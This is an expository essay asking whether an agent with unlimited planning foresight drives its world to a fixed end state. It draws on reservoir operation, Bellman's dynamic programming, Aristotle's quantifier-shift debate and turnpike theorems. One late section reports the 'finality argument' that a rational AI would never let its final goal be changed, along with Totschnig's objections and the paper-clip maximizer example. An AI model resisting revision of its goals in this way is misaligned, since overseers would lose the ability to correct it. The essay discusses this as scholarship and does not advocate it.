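# Does unlimited foresight lead an intelligent agent to a fixed end state? The argument and the teleology objection

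## The argument and the ideas it uses

Planning is choosing present actions for their later effects. Control engineers, growth economists and decision theorists have all studied how an agent's actions depend on how far ahead it looks. An agent that could look ahead without limit would deal with problems long before they arose, and a world from which an agent keeps removing problems seems bound to settle into some final condition. Philosophers and biologists have long objected that this kind of reasoning is teleological, meaning that it treats a future end as though it were directing present events.

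### A reservoir and its manager

Suppose a manager runs a reservoir that supplies two towns and some farmland. If she plans one day ahead, she reads the gauge and releases what the towns will need tomorrow. If she plans a year ahead, she stores the spring snowmelt for August and lowers the water in late winter to make room for the next melt. If she plans without limit, she also considers silt filling the basin, ageing concrete, growing towns and the kind of flood that comes once in 500 years. She can dredge, plant the slopes upstream so that less soil washes down, build a second spillway, and sign contracts that hold demand steady. Each of these jobs makes the later years more alike. If she continues long enough, the reservoir seems to be heading for a state where nothing more needs doing.

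Engineers solve shorter versions of this problem in practice. *Nested algorithms for optimal reservoir operation* (2016), a doctoral thesis, solves one for the Knezevo reservoir in North Macedonia, balancing eight objectives: the needs of two towns, two agricultural users and the river's ecology, a minimum and a maximum water level, and hydropower. This work already uses most of the terms that the argument needs.

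The manager is the *agent*, something that acts on its surroundings and chooses its actions by how they affect its aims. The *state* is a description of her world at one moment, as complete as the problem requires. In the thesis it consists of two numbers, the stored water and the inflow. The storage in the next period equals the old storage plus inflow, minus release and evaporation. A state can leave out a lot and still be complete enough. For example, the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* (2023) gives a thermostat six states (the heater off or heating, the room cold, comfortable or hot), which omit nearly everything about the house but are enough to decide what the thermostat should do.

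A *policy* is a rule that assigns an action to each state the agent may meet. Unlike a timetable, it covers the dry years that never come as well as those that do. The *planning horizon* is how far into the future the agent counts consequences when it chooses. The *discount factor* is a number between 0 and 1 by which the agent multiplies a consequence's value once for each period of delay, so a higher factor means a more patient agent. At 0.95 a year, flood damage of 100 in fifty years counts as about 8 today; at 0.99, it counts as about 60. Horizon and patience are separate, since a manager may look centuries ahead but care very little about what happens then.

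The two come together in the Bellman equation, the standard tool for problems of this sort:

V(x) = min [ g + γ V(x′) ]

Here V(x) is the lowest total cost obtainable from state x onward, g is the cost of the current period, γ is the discount factor and x′ is the next state, which depends on how much water the manager releases. She needs only the cost of this period and the value of V for each state she could be in next, so she doesn't have to compare whole futures. A planner finds those values by starting from the last period and working backward. The thesis illustrates the procedure with four seasons and four storage levels (5, 10, 15 and 20 units), and rules out any move that breaks the water balance.

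Three more terms describe where a system goes. If the reservoir stands at 15 units and inflow always equals release plus evaporation, the level stays at 15 and the reservoir is in a *steady state*. If it stands at 10 units every spring, 20 every summer, 15 every autumn and 5 every winter, it is in a *cycle*, which means it repeats the same states in the same order without end. Someone who read the gauge only once a year, on the same date, would mistake this cycle for a steady state. An *attractor* is a state or set of states that a system approaches from many starting points, with or without an agent. The Santa Fe Institute's *When is a basin of attraction like an octopus?* (2021) gives the example of a pendulum, which ends at its lowest point wherever it begins. The starting points that lead to the same end make up its *basin of attraction*. A dam with an open spillway and no operator also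 has an attractor, because if inflow is steady and larger than the losses, the water rises to the spillway's lip from any lower level and stays there.

*Teleology* is the explanation of a thing or process by the end or purpose it serves. An example is "The level is low in March in order to leave room for the melt." When a manager runs the dam, this is harmless shorthand for what she intends. It is harder to defend saying "The water rises in order to reach the lip" about the dam that nobody runs.

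### Four premises and a conclusion

No single published text states the whole argument. What follows is a reconstruction from published relatives of its parts.

1. The agent can plan to any future date.
2. It foresees disturbances to its aims and finds it worthwhile to remove them early.
3. Each removal narrows the range of possible futures.
4. A future narrowed in this way ends in the state that the agent's aims favour.

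Therefore the world converges on a fixed *goal state*, a state or small set of states that the agent aims to reach and stay in. An observer sees the world moving toward an end.

Premise 1 idealises the agent. Foresight requires some kind of model. In a related theorem, Conant and Ashby proved that, under what they describe as very broad conditions, any regulator that is both maximally successful and maximally simple must be isomorphic with the system it regulates (roughly, its structure must match the system's part for part). A manager who knows nothing about the river, for example, cannot keep it in order. But the theorem does not specify how far ahead the model must predict, so the unlimited reach in premise 1 remains an assumption.

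Premise 2 requires the manager both to foresee the flood and to find the second spillway worth building now. In the simplest case, she weighs a cost C today against damage D in n years and builds if C is less than γⁿD, where γ is her annual discount factor. A spillway that costs 30 and prevents damage of 100 in fifty years passes this test if γ is 0.99 and fails it if γ is 0.95. So the agent needs to be patient enough, as well as far-sighted, for premise 2 to hold.

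The idea closest to premise 3 comes from cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in machines and organisms. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, Ashby (1956) wrote that a regulator stands between disturbances and the quantities that matter, and reduces the variety (the number of distinct possibilities) that gets through. In his example, a buyer tests two water-baths for a day against similar disturbances, compares their temperature records, and prefers the bath whose record gives no information about the heat or cold that reached it. Similarly, nobody could tell a drought year from a flood year by reading a flow gauge downstream of a perfectly run dam. Premise 3 goes further than Ashby did, because it is about possible futures as a whole, while he was writing about the protected quantity.

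Premise 4 has two parts: the aims favour some state, and narrowing leads there. Some definitions of planning build in the first part. *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, in its second edition, defines planning as finding a sequence of actions to achieve a goal. But according to *Infinite-Horizon Problems*, part of a textbook on planning, most problems in stochastic control theory and artificial intelligence specify no goal set, only a cost to minimise or a reward to maximise over a number of stages. The manager's job is similar, since every day has its costs and there is no day on which she has finished. Ferrero (2022), in *Agency and time*, describes a related contrast between *telic* actions such as building a house, which are complete when the house stands, and *atelic* ones such as walking, which have no such finishing point. Premise 4 requires running a reservoir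 to be like a telic action.

Alex Flint comes closest to the whole argument. In the essay *The ground of optimization*, he defines an "optimizing system" as one that tends to move from a broad basin of attraction to a small set of target configurations, despite disturbances along the way. His example is a building crew in a sealed chamber with materials, food and a blueprint. If someone slips in at night and takes down a wall, the crew rebuilds it the next day and still finishes the house. This covers the conclusion and much of premises 2 to 4. However, Flint's definition only identifies which systems converge. It doesn't establish whether lengthening an agent's horizon turns the agent and its world into such a system.

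### How much the conclusion claims

"The world converges on a fixed goal state, and an observer sees it moving toward an end" can be read as three claims of quite different strength.

The strongest claim is that the world comes to rest in one state, as when the reservoir reaches 15 units and stays there. A weaker claim is that the range of possible futures narrows. If the world comes to rest in one particular state, the range also narrows, at least in the long run. But the range can narrow without the world coming to rest, so showing that foresight makes the world predictable is not enough to establish the stronger claim. Suppose the manager does her work so well that the reservoir goes through the same levels every year: 10, 20, 15, and 5 units. Only one future remains possible, but the water level keeps changing.

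The weakest claim is that the world merely looks directed, which requires very little. *Deep teleology in artificial systems* (2002) describes a process in which the past allows several possible present states, each of these allows several successors, and so on for k steps. A criterion then selects one of the final states, and the present state that leads to it becomes the actual one. This process looks purposeful at every moment, whatever k is, and nothing in the set-up requires it ever to settle. A world can also look directed without containing an agent. Flint compares a ball rolling to the bottom of a valley with the same ball accompanied by a robot whose goal is to get it there. On a clear slope, the ball reaches the bottom in both cases. If there is a barrier across the slope, gravity leaves the ball resting against it, while a capable robot lifts the ball over.

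*Defining optimization* points out that one could call the exact outcome of any path the thing the system was "optimizing" for. Even a ball that stops halfway would count as optimizing for the place where it stopped. The weakest claim therefore needs a further condition, such as recovery from disturbances, to be informative. Even recovery does not show that the system has an inner goal. The entry *Goal-Directedness* on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI, describes agents that bring their environment to a certain state or set of states without explicitly representing a goal.

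### Arbitrarily far and infinitely far

Under Premise 1, the agent can plan to any future date, however remote, but each plan still has a last day. This is weaker than planning over an infinite future all at once. *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* makes a similar distinction. An *indefinite horizon* planner looks ahead a finite number of stages that is not fixed in advance, like a traveller who does not know how many steps the journey will take. An *infinite horizon* planner plans to keep going forever. The textbook's example is the module that keeps a legged robot upright, which cannot stop once the robot is stable because the robot would fall over.

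The two kinds of plan need different things to be well defined. A finite plan needs some value for the water left at the end; without one, emptying the reservoir on the last day costs nothing, and the best plan may well empty it. *Nested algorithms for optimal reservoir operation* accordingly requires a boundary condition or a penalty on the final state when the horizon is finite, and a discount factor when it is infinite. The reason for the discount factor is that endless sums can swallow differences. A policy that earns 1 a day forever and a policy that earns 2 a day forever both add up to infinity, so their totals cannot rank them. With discounting the totals become 1/(1 − γ) and 2/(1 − γ), and the better policy wins. (Comparing long-run averages is another way to rank them.)

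Making finite plans longer and longer does not always lead to a best plan for an endless future. Suppose the manager can sell the whole reservoir once, does not discount, and faces a price of 2 − 1/n in year n. The price is 1 in the first year and 1.5 in the second, and it keeps rising without ever reaching 2. If she plans ten years ahead, the best plan is to sell in year ten at 1.9. If she plans a hundred years ahead, it is to sell in year one hundred at 1.99. Every finite horizon has a best plan, but the endless future has none, because waiting one more year beats any date she picks and never selling earns nothing. If she draws up a new ten-year plan every January, she will never sell, because each plan puts the sale in its final year.

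This matters for the argument because convergence is a claim about the endless run, and premise 1 provides only plans that stop.

### The teleology objection

People who call the argument teleological may mean that its conclusion is false, and that worlds with far-sighted agents do not tend toward any particular end state. Or they may mean that the explanation is illegitimate, even if the conclusion is true. Suppose the reservoir does settle at 15 units. Explaining last year's dredging by that later level seems to treat something that did not yet exist as a cause. Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, ask how future states can cause current events. The philosopher Ernest Nagel, quoted in *Teleology and the Concepts of Causation*, said that critics equate teleology with the belief that "future events are active agents in their own realization". The Stanford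 Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996) lists backwards causation among the standard complaints. A long enough gauge record would count for or against the charge of falsehood, but not the charge of illegitimacy, which concerns what may count as a cause.

The steps of the argument can fail separately. Premise 4 assumes that steady aims pick out a state, so it depends on whether a plan, a goal and a state can each be fixed without the others. The inference from premise 1 to the conclusion raises the mathematical question of whether a long horizon leads an agent to a steady state. Control theorists and economists have studied this question through the turnpike property, the tendency of optimal plans over long horizons to spend most of their time near one steady state. Optimal plans that cycle or wander test the step from narrowing to rest. Premises 2 and 3 depend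 on when it is better to act early, and on whether early action makes the whole world more predictable or only the part the agent cares about. The charge of illegitimacy is connected to biology, where the dispute over purposes is oldest. Evolution, the biosphere and human history have no obvious planner, so they test how much of the argument survives without premise 1. For AI systems, the question is whether an observer who sees a system move toward an end has good reason to attribute a goal to it.

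## A fixed plan, a fixed goal and a fixed state

A reservoir manager has a fixed plan if she decides today on all her releases for the next century, and a fixed goal if she wants the same thing on every day of that century. The reservoir is in a fixed state if the water stays at one level throughout. In everyday examples the three go together: a builder works from one blueprint, wants one house, and leaves the house standing when he goes. Premise 4 requires them to go together for every far-sighted agent, which is not true in general.

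### From a fixed plan to a fixed state

The case most favourable to the argument is a manager with a perfect model of a *deterministic* world, in which each state and action lead to exactly one next state. Suppose that 14 units of water flow in every spring, 8 every summer, 1 every autumn and 9 every winter, with no evaporation. Suppose also that the cheapest plan is to release 4 units in spring, 13 in summer, 11 in autumn and 4 in winter. She can predict every inflow and water level, so she can schedule a hundred years of releases without checking the gauge again.

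She will have no reason to rewrite the plan halfway through, because an optimal plan satisfies what Bellman (1954), in *The Theory of Dynamic Programming*, called the *principle of optimality*. Whatever the first decisions were, the remaining ones must be optimal for the state that the first ones produced. Suppose the plan reaches autumn with 15 units in store, and some other series of releases from there would cost less than the planned one. She could then keep the spring and summer releases, switch to the cheaper series in autumn, and lower the total cost. But the plan was already the cheapest, so no cheaper series exists. The Bellman equation follows from this principle.

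The proof assumes that her values in autumn agree with the ones she had in spring, but they may not. Ferrero, introducing work by the philosopher Chrisoula Andreou, notes that *hyperbolic* discounting, which penalises a delay more heavily when it is near, can reverse an agent's rankings as time passes. Suppose the manager divides each benefit by one plus the number of years until it arrives. She can sell some stored water for 60 in year ten, or hold it and sell for 100 in year eleven. Today the two sales are worth about 5.5 and 8.3 to her, so she plans to hold. In year ten they are worth 60 and 50, so she sells. A constant discount factor never causes this reversal, because the ratio between the discounted values of the two sales stays the same however far off they are.

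With a constant discount factor, her plan never changes, but the amount of water still follows the yearly cycle of 10, 20, 15 and 5 units. The seasons cause this cycle, though economists have also found optimal plans that cycle without seasons.

When chance affects outcomes, even a fixed policy does not determine a fixed path. Bellman started from a practical problem, which was that comparing whole sequences of decisions takes far too much work. If the manager can choose among four storage levels each season, ten years allow up to 4⁴⁰ timetables, about a trillion trillion. A rule that gives one decision for each level in each season has only 160 entries. In a deterministic world, she could use either the timetable or the rule and make the same releases. But Bellman called listing sequences "virtually impossible" when a decision determines only the odds of what comes next. If each season may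 turn out wet or dry, ten years of weather can unfold in 2⁴⁰ ways, about a trillion. The manager can fix her policy in advance, but which of those histories occurs depends on the weather.

One of Bellman's examples has a fixed policy and a fixed end state that nobody wants. A miner owns two gold mines, Anaconda and Bonanza, and one machine. Each time he uses the machine in a mine, it either extracts a fixed fraction of the gold there and survives, or extracts nothing and breaks beyond repair. The odds and the fractions differ between the mines. The best policy is to dig in whichever mine has the higher ratio of immediate expected gain to immediate expected loss. If the machine has a 90 per cent chance of surviving each dig, its chance of still working after fifty digs is about half of one per cent. The machine will almost certainly end up broken even though the miner follows the best possible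 policy, so an observer would be wrong to infer that this end state is his goal.

### What an agent can value

Whether a steady goal picks out a state depends partly on what the agent values. Bellman's first formulation puts all the value on the *end state*. For example, the manager might have a thirty-year contract that pays her only for the level on the day she hands over. Such a goal does pick out a state, but only for one day. The physicist Max Tegmark, cited in *Fully Autonomous AI* (Totschnig, 2020), has suggested that a truly well-defined goal would specify how all the particles in the universe should be arranged at a certain time. Even this much more ambitious goal leaves open what the particles should do a moment later.

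Value can also attach to *single moments* and add up along the way, as in the reservoir problem, where every season has its cost. In a simple model from Bellman, an owner divides a stock x into two parts, y and x − y. The first part earns g(y) and shrinks to ay, and the second earns h(x − y) and shrinks to b(x − y), where a and b lie between 0 and 1. He then divides what is left in the same way, and keeps going, aiming for the largest total return. However well he chooses, the stock shrinks toward zero, where it earns nothing. The system converges, as it did with the gold machine, but here bad luck plays no part. The owner valued the returns along the way, and the end state is what remains after he has collected them.

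An agent can also value *whole histories*. Suppose the manager has promised the two towns that they will take turns being served first in a drought. Two histories may both end with 15 units in the reservoir, even though she kept the promise in one and broke it in the other. An agent that values whole histories can want any pattern, including one that never settles.

She could turn this into a goal about states by adding a record to her description of the world. For the promise, she only needs to record which town went first last time. But if her aim depends on the entire past, the record has to grow every day, so no state described this way can persist or recur. The water might be still while the "state" changes daily. Whether a world comes to rest therefore depends in part on what the description includes.

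### Four forms of aim

Aims also differ in what they require over time. Linear temporal logic, a formal language computer scientists use to specify how programs should behave, can express these differences exactly. Let p be a statement that is true or false in each state, such as "the level is above 10". The symbol □ means "at every time from now on" and ◇ means "at some time from now on".

| Aim | Formula | Reservoir example | Must the world come to rest? |
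|---|---|---|---|
| Eventually p, and p ever after | ◇□p | Get the level above 10 and keep it there | Only if p is true of just one state |
| Always p | □p | Never let the towns run dry | Only if p is true of just one state |
| p again and again | □◇p | Fill the reservoir to the brim again and again | No, though resting at the brim would satisfy it |
| More each period | x(t+1) > x(t) | Deliver more water each year than the year before | No, and it can't |

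The fourth aim compares amounts at successive times, which a formula built only from p, □ and ◇ cannot do.

The seasonal plan shows how much these differ. Its levels of 10, 20, 15 and 5 satisfy "always between 5 and 20" and "at 20 again and again", but not "eventually at 20, and at 20 ever after". The first two aims in the table require a fixed state only when p is extremely detailed. If p is "the level is exactly 15", the water level has to stay fixed, but the gates, the river and the towns can go on changing. To keep the whole world fixed, p would have to describe all of it. Most aims people have are *standing conditions*, which are things to keep true while much else changes.

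Growth rules out a steady state but not convergence. If the manager's deliveries follow the same pattern as the sale price of 2 − 1/n in the earlier example, they grow every year but still approach a limit. If she has to increase deliveries by at least one unit each year, they grow without limit.

Premise 1 provides plans of any length, but each has a last day, which makes it hard to tell the first aim from the third. A plan that stops satisfies "eventually p, and p ever after" exactly when p holds on the last day. The same is true of "p again and again", because there is no later day on which p could return. A manager who wants a permanently full reservoir and one who only wants it full from time to time would therefore accept the same ten-year plans, and the same thousand-year plans. Their aims differ only over an endless future.

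### A definition on which goals are never left

Some definitions of a goal make it a state that an agent stays in once it arrives. The philosopher of physics Butterfield (2012) gives one in *Laws, Causation and Dynamics at Different Levels*. He wanted to use the mathematics of changing states to restate some kinds of control that the cosmologist George Ellis had described in words. In his model, a population of individuals moves among *macro-states*, each of which groups together many detailed states. At any time, each individual has one macro-state as its goal, which may depend on its own history and its environment's. An individual stays in its goal if it is already there, and otherwise moves to a random macro-state and tries again.

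Butterfield requires that an individual that enters its goal state stays there forever, and that this state remains its goal as its history continues. He sums this up by saying that "a goal-state is an attractor". If the random moves sometimes land on the goal, every individual reaches its goal in the long run. With four equally likely macro-states, only about 3 individuals in 1,000 would still be searching after twenty moves.

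This is a clear account of a goal state, but it can't support premise 4, because the convergence comes from the rule that nobody leaves. The individuals don't plan or foresee anything. Butterfield acknowledges that random search of this kind doesn't merit the names "control", "feedback" or "learning", and says that one could add rules by which a system compares its present state with its goal and reduces the difference. Such rules would explain how the system reaches its goal, but not why it should stay there if circumstances changed. If a third town were built downstream after the manager had reached her goal of 15 units, she would have a good reason to choose a new level, but on Butterfield's definition she couldn't. In Ellis's description, which Butterfield quotes, goals adapt to experience, whereas Butterfield's goals can vary with history only until the individual reaches one.

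His goals also don't require the system to come to rest. A macro-state such as "between 10 and 20 units" contains many levels, and the water can move among them forever without leaving the goal. In the table's terms, his individuals achieve "eventually p, and p ever after", where p may be quite broad.

### Activities with no finishing point

A goal may also be something to do. Aristotle, in the *Metaphysics*, separated *movements*, such as building, learning and slimming, from *actualities*, such as seeing, understanding and living well. Something is an actuality if a person can be doing it and have done it at the same moment. Someone who is seeing has already seen, but someone who is learning has not yet learnt. A movement aims at a result and stops when it is reached, whereas living well is complete at each moment and nothing in it would bring it to a stop. Myles Burnyeat argues in *Kinēsis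 vs. energeia* that the passage does not fit the programme of the book it appears in. That matters for how we read the *Metaphysics*, but it doesn't affect the distinction.

Ferrero's telic and atelic actions derive from this pair, but Aristotle classes walking as a movement, while Ferrero treats it as atelic. Both classifications make sense, because a walk to the market is finished on arrival, while a stroll has no point at which it is finished. The same steps can count as either, depending on the walker's aim.

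Running a reservoir combines jobs that finish, such as dredging or building a second spillway, with supplying the towns, which doesn't. Ferrero compares such activities to a *perpetuum mobile*, a piece of music that could continue without end, although each phrase in it has to reach its own resolution. A manager with unlimited foresight could complete any number of jobs with definite end states, and supplying the towns would still have no end state.

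### One end for every plan

It is tempting to reply that if every job has an end, there must be an end that all of them lead to. This is a mistake in logic called the *quantifier shift*. The move is from

∀x ∃y (x aims at y) to ∃y ∀x (x aims at y)

or from "every plan has some end" to "there is some one end that every plan has". Green (2015), in *Aristotle's Illicit Quantifier Shift*, illustrates it with families: all fathers have a child, but there is no child that all fathers have.

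This mistake can enter the argument from foresight at several points. Each of the manager's finite plans ends in some state, but the ten-year plan and the hundred-year plan may end in different ones. Similarly, a ball on a hilly landscape may come to rest from every starting point, but where it stops depends on which valley it started in. An observer who predicts a single final condition for the world needs the claim that every start leads to the same resting state, which is stronger than the claim that every start leads to some resting state.

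The most famous accusation of this error is against Aristotle, for an argument in the *Nicomachean Ethics*. He begins by observing that every art, inquiry, action and pursuit seems to aim at some good. In chapter 2, he supposes that we want some end for its own sake and everything else for the sake of that end. He also supposes that we don't choose everything for the sake of something further, since choosing would then go on to infinity and leave desire "empty and vain". He concludes that the end we want for its own sake must be the chief good.

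In *Intention* (1957), Anscombe criticised this as a proof that a person's actions have a final end. On her reading, Aristotle moves from the claim that every chain of means and ends must stop somewhere to the claim that there is one place where they all must stop. She still held that intentional action requires that some chains of reasons occur. Peter Geach made the same accusation, and J. L. Ackrill gave a textual reason for reading Aristotle this way. He argued that the remark about infinity has no purpose in the sentence unless it is there to prove that a single end exists.

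Vranas (2005) surveys the replies in *Aristotle on the Best Good*. Many commentators, including Anthony Kenny and Richard Kraut, hold that Aristotle supposes a single end in this sentence without claiming to have proved it. Vranas prefers a reading that Michael Wedin proposed in 1981, on which both suppositions are premises and the argument needs both. Suppose that we pursue everything for the sake of an end *a*, and that we pursue at least one end for the sake of nothing else. Every end other than *a* serves *a*, so the end that serves nothing else must be *a*. There also can't be a second end *b* for whose sake we pursue everything, because then *a*, which serves nothing else, would serve *b*. The two premises therefore validly imply that there is exactly one chief good.

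Vranas does find a subtler mistake in the remark about infinity. Ruling out endless chains of purposes doesn't guarantee a last link, because a chain can loop back on itself. The manager may sell water to pay for repairs, repair the dam so that it holds water, and hold water in order to sell it. She has only three purposes, and none of them is final. Vranas thinks the mistake is subtle enough to excuse. It is a second way premise 4 can go wrong, since even a short list of purposes may have no end point.

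Green also defends Aristotle against the charge of fallacy, arguing that "the good" in the opening sentence refers to goodness in general, which relates to particular goods roughly as colour relates to red. *The Alleged Fallacy in Nicomachean Ethics I.2* reads him as describing a tree of activities with a highest end, while allowing for other trees with their own highest ends. *Revisiting the Boy-and-Girl Fallacy at Nicomachean Ethics I 2* (2021) bases its defence on one manuscript's wording of the conclusion. The most recent defence, *The Argument for a Final End in Nicomachean Ethics 1. 1-2* (2026), reads Aristotle as giving advice. On this reading, rational agents do better to organise their lives around one final end, and "empty" desire is a failure of practical reason rather than an impossibility.

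Chapter 7 gives the defenders some support. Aristotle writes there that if there is more than one end of action, these will be the goods achievable by action, which would be odd if he thought he had already proved that there is only one. Vranas replies that the passage is inconclusive, because Aristotle never mentions the possibility that there is no such end. It matters little to the argument about foresight who is right, because these writers defend Aristotle by denying that he relied on the bare inference from "every" to "one", and none of them shows that the inference is valid. Reading him as an adviser wouldn't help premise 4 either, since agents may lack the single end they would do better to have.

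Even a single final end need not be a state of rest. Aristotle, the philosopher most often accused of assuming one end for all action, thought that this end was happiness, which he defines as "activity of soul in accordance with virtue" over a complete life. He rejects the mere possession of virtue as the final end partly because a person could possess it while asleep, or while doing nothing for a lifetime.

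### Whether the goal itself stays fixed

So far the agent's goal has stayed the same and only the world has changed. Totschnig questions whether a rational agent would keep one goal. He finds wide agreement in the field of artificial intelligence that it would, and he calls the usual case for this the *finality argument*. A rational agent judges every possible action by its current final goal. Replacing that goal is itself an action, and it would make the current goal less likely to be achieved, so the agent will always decide against it. Put another way, only a higher goal could justify the change, and by definition no goal is higher than the final one. Totschnig attributes the argument to Nick Bostrom, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Stephen Omohundro, among others.

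Totschnig objects that the argument separates what an agent wants from what it believes. The terms of a goal depend on an understanding of the world, and an agent that learns will come to understand them differently. He borrows an example from the philosopher Steve Petersen, in which a machine's goal is to make as many paper clips as possible. If it uses up all the paper, and all the people who might clip it, what it does next depends on whether it still counts bent wires as paper clips. Totschnig argues that stating the goal in technical terms only moves the problem to those terms. The definition of a metre, for example, refers to light, a vacuum and a second, and these terms rest on physical theories that might turn out to be confused. An agent with a goal about phlogiston, the substance that chemists once thought burning things gave off, would have to decide what its instructions could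 mean now.

Totschnig goes further and argues that a general intelligence would understand what goals are, and would know that a goal has authority only if some value or principle supports it. It would therefore drop any goal it found to lack such support. He holds that this follows whether values come from the objective world, from reason, from evolution or from the agent's own will.

Defenders of the finality argument have an answer to the evidence that people change their deepest aims. They say human motives are a jumble left by evolution, so a person who gives up politics for family life never had a truly final goal. Totschnig grants that this is probably right in some cases. But their main reply is the finality argument itself, that an agent judges any proposed revision by its present goals, and it is a strong reply to his claim about unsupported goals. Suppose the agent discovers that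 nothing supports its goal. If it already cared about having properly supported goals, then that was its more final goal, and it is using it to revise the other one. The discovery gives it no reason to change if it never cared about such support. Totschnig needs an agent that is moved simply by understanding what makes a goal valid, and he asserts more than he shows that a general intelligence would be like this.

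Totschnig's point about meaning is harder to answer. Defenders can say that the goal stays the same in name, and he agrees that it may, but its meaning can still change. For example, the reservoir manager's successors might all accept the instruction to keep the river healthy. One generation may take this to mean clear water, the next plenty of fish, and a later one the pattern of flooding from before the dam. Each generation would run the river differently, even though none of them decided to change the goal.

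## When a long horizon leads to a steady state

Suppose the manager's goal and its meaning stay fixed while she makes longer and longer plans. Economists and mathematicians have proved that, for a large class of problems, her plans will come to have the same shape. She moves quickly toward a particular steady state, spends most of the horizon near it, and may leave it shortly before the end. This is the turnpike property, and the theorems about it are the best formal support for the argument from foresight. However, they don't fully establish the argument's conclusion, and they require conditions that have little to do with how far ahead the agent can foresee.

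### Saving, growth and motorways

Economists came across the property while studying how much a country should save. In 1928, Frank Ramsey described an economy with one good and unchanging population and technology. Under the best saving plan, its capital approaches the amount that gives the highest well-being the country can sustain. In the 1930s, John von Neumann described an economy with many goods, in which each production process uses up some goods and produces others. He proved that, under certain conditions, there is a fastest rate at which all the stocks can grow in fixed proportions.

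*Samuelson Turnpike and Optimal Growth Theory, 1940s–1960s* (Chu, 2021) traces Paul Samuelson's first paper on the subject, written in 1949, to the 1945 version of von Neumann's article. The name "turnpike" came from a 1958 book by Robert Dorfman, Samuelson and Robert Solow. Their planner starts with one mix of capital goods and wants as much as possible of another mix at a set date. If the date is far off, the best plan is to convert the economy to von Neumann's proportions, let it grow at the maximum rate, and convert it to the desired mix near the end. The three economists wrote that this is "exactly like a turnpike paralleled by a network of minor roads" (a turnpike is an American toll motorway). A driver on a short trip keeps to the minor roads. On a long trip, joining the motorway is faster, even if it adds a few miles at either end.

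This planner values only the end state, but keeps the economy in different proportions for most of the time because it grows fastest that way. The economy doesn't come to rest there either, since the amounts keep growing while the proportions stay fixed. Later economists mostly gave the planner Ramsey's aim of maximizing total well-being along the way. *Two-Sector Growth, Optimal Growth, and the Turnpike* (Spear and Young, 2013) traces how the meaning of "turnpike" changed between the 1958 book and the later models of Tjalling Koopmans and Lionel McKenzie.

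Control engineers found the same pattern independently. Wilde and Kokotovic called it a "dichotomy" in 1972. According to *Turnpike Properties in Optimal Control* (Faulwasser and Grüne, 2020), precise definitions of the turnpike property remained uncommon for fifty or sixty years after 1958, and most authors called whatever they had proved a turnpike result.

### The linear-quadratic theorem

Trélat and Zuazua (2025), in *Turnpike in optimal control and beyond*, give an elementary proof for *linear-quadratic* problems, in which the state responds linearly to the control and the cost is quadratic. The planner faces

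ẋ = Ax + Bu, with x(0) = x₀ and x(T) = x₁

and minimises

∫₀ᵀ [ (x − x_d)ᵀQ(x − x_d) + (u − u_d)ᵀU(u − u_d) ] dt

Here x is the state, a list of n numbers, and ẋ is its rate of change. The control u is what the planner sets at each moment, such as the opening of the gates. T is the horizon, and x₀ and x₁ are the required states at the start and the end. The matrix A describes how the state changes when the control is zero, and B describes the effect of the control. The planner's targets are x_d for the state and u_d for the control, and the matrices Q and U set the penalties for missing them. Q and U must be *positive definite*, meaning that every miss carries a positive penalty. The raised ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row, so that each product is a single number.

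There is also a simpler problem with no time in it. Among all pairs of state and control that satisfy Ax + Bu = 0, and so keep the state where it is, one pair has the lowest running cost. Call it x̄ and ū. The theorem is that, for every horizon T above some minimum length and every time t between 0 and T, the optimal plan satisfies

‖x(t) − x̄‖ + ‖u(t) − ū‖ + ‖λ(t) − λ̄‖ ≤ C ( ‖x₀ − x̄‖ + ‖x₁ − x̄‖ ) ( e^(−νt) + e^(−ν(T−t)) )

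The double bars measure distance, so the left side adds up how far the plan is from the steady state at time t. Up to sign and scale, the *costate* λ measures how much the remaining cost would change if the state changed slightly. Its value at the steady state is λ̄. On the right, C and ν are positive constants that depend on A, B, Q and U but not on the horizon or the two end points. The first bracket is larger when the plan has to start or finish far from the steady state.

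The last bracket contains the two decaying exponentials. The term e^(−νt) starts at 1 and decays toward 0. The term e^(−ν(T−t)) starts near 0 and rises to 1 at the end. Halfway through, both equal e^(−νT/2), so doubling the horizon squares this factor, for example from 1/100 to 1/10,000.

The theorem requires the system to be *controllable*, meaning that the control can move it from any state to any other. Trélat and Zuazua test for this with the Kalman condition: the matrices B, AB, A²B and so on up to Aⁿ⁻¹B, placed side by side, must have rank n. In other words, the control's direct pushes and its indirect ones through the system's own motion must together cover every direction in which the state can vary. Suppose the reservoir has a side pool that no gate or channel reaches and whose level never changes. Plans that start with different pool levels can't all approach one steady state. If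 the required end state has a different pool level from the starting state, no plan can reach it.

A steady state also has to exist. *Partial Exponential Turnpike Phenomenon in Linear-Convex Optimal Control* (2026) formally requires that, in linear systems with a constant push, some combination of state and control can cancel the push. If silt builds up in the reservoir at a constant rate and nobody can dredge it, the plans have no steady state to approach, however far ahead the manager looks.

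### Where the two exponentials come from

An optimal plan has to satisfy Pontryagin's maximum principle, a set of equations that link the state and the costate. If we measure both from their steady values and call the combined deviation z, the equations reduce to ż = Mz, where M is a fixed matrix. Trélat and Zuazua show that controllability and positive penalties rule out motions that oscillate forever without growing or shrinking. Of the 2n independent motions, half shrink over time and half grow. The optimal plan combines both, but the growing motions have to stay tiny until near the end, since otherwise the state would be far from x₁ at time T. So the deviation has one part that fades after the start and another that builds up just before the end.

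The smallest example has one number for the state and one for the control. The state's rate of change is the control itself, ẋ = u, the running cost is x² + u², and x has to be 1 at both ends. The best steady state is clearly x = 0 with u = 0, which costs nothing. The optimality equations reduce to ẍ = x, where ẍ is the rate of change of ẋ. The solution that meets both end conditions is

x(t) = cosh(t − T/2) / cosh(T/2) = ( e^(−t) + e^(−(T−t)) ) / ( 1 + e^(−T) )

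where cosh z is short for (eᶻ + e⁻ᶻ)/2. The second form shows the theorem's two exponentials directly, with ν = 1.

| Horizon T | State at the midpoint | Share of time with x above 0.1 | Cost of the best plan | Cost of holding x at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.65 | 100% | 1.52 | 2 |
| 10 | 0.013 | 46% | 2.00 | 10 |
| 20 | 0.00009 | 23% | 2.00 | 20 |

With the short horizon, the trip down to 0 and back is hardly worth making. With longer ones, the planner makes the full trip, and its cost levels off at 2. The state is above 0.1 for about 4.6 units of time whether the horizon is 10 or 10,000, and it never quite reaches 0. In other linear-quadratic problems, the state may pass through its steady value. But Trélat and Zuazua prove that the state and the costate never reach their steady values at the same moment unless the plan starts and ends at the steady state.

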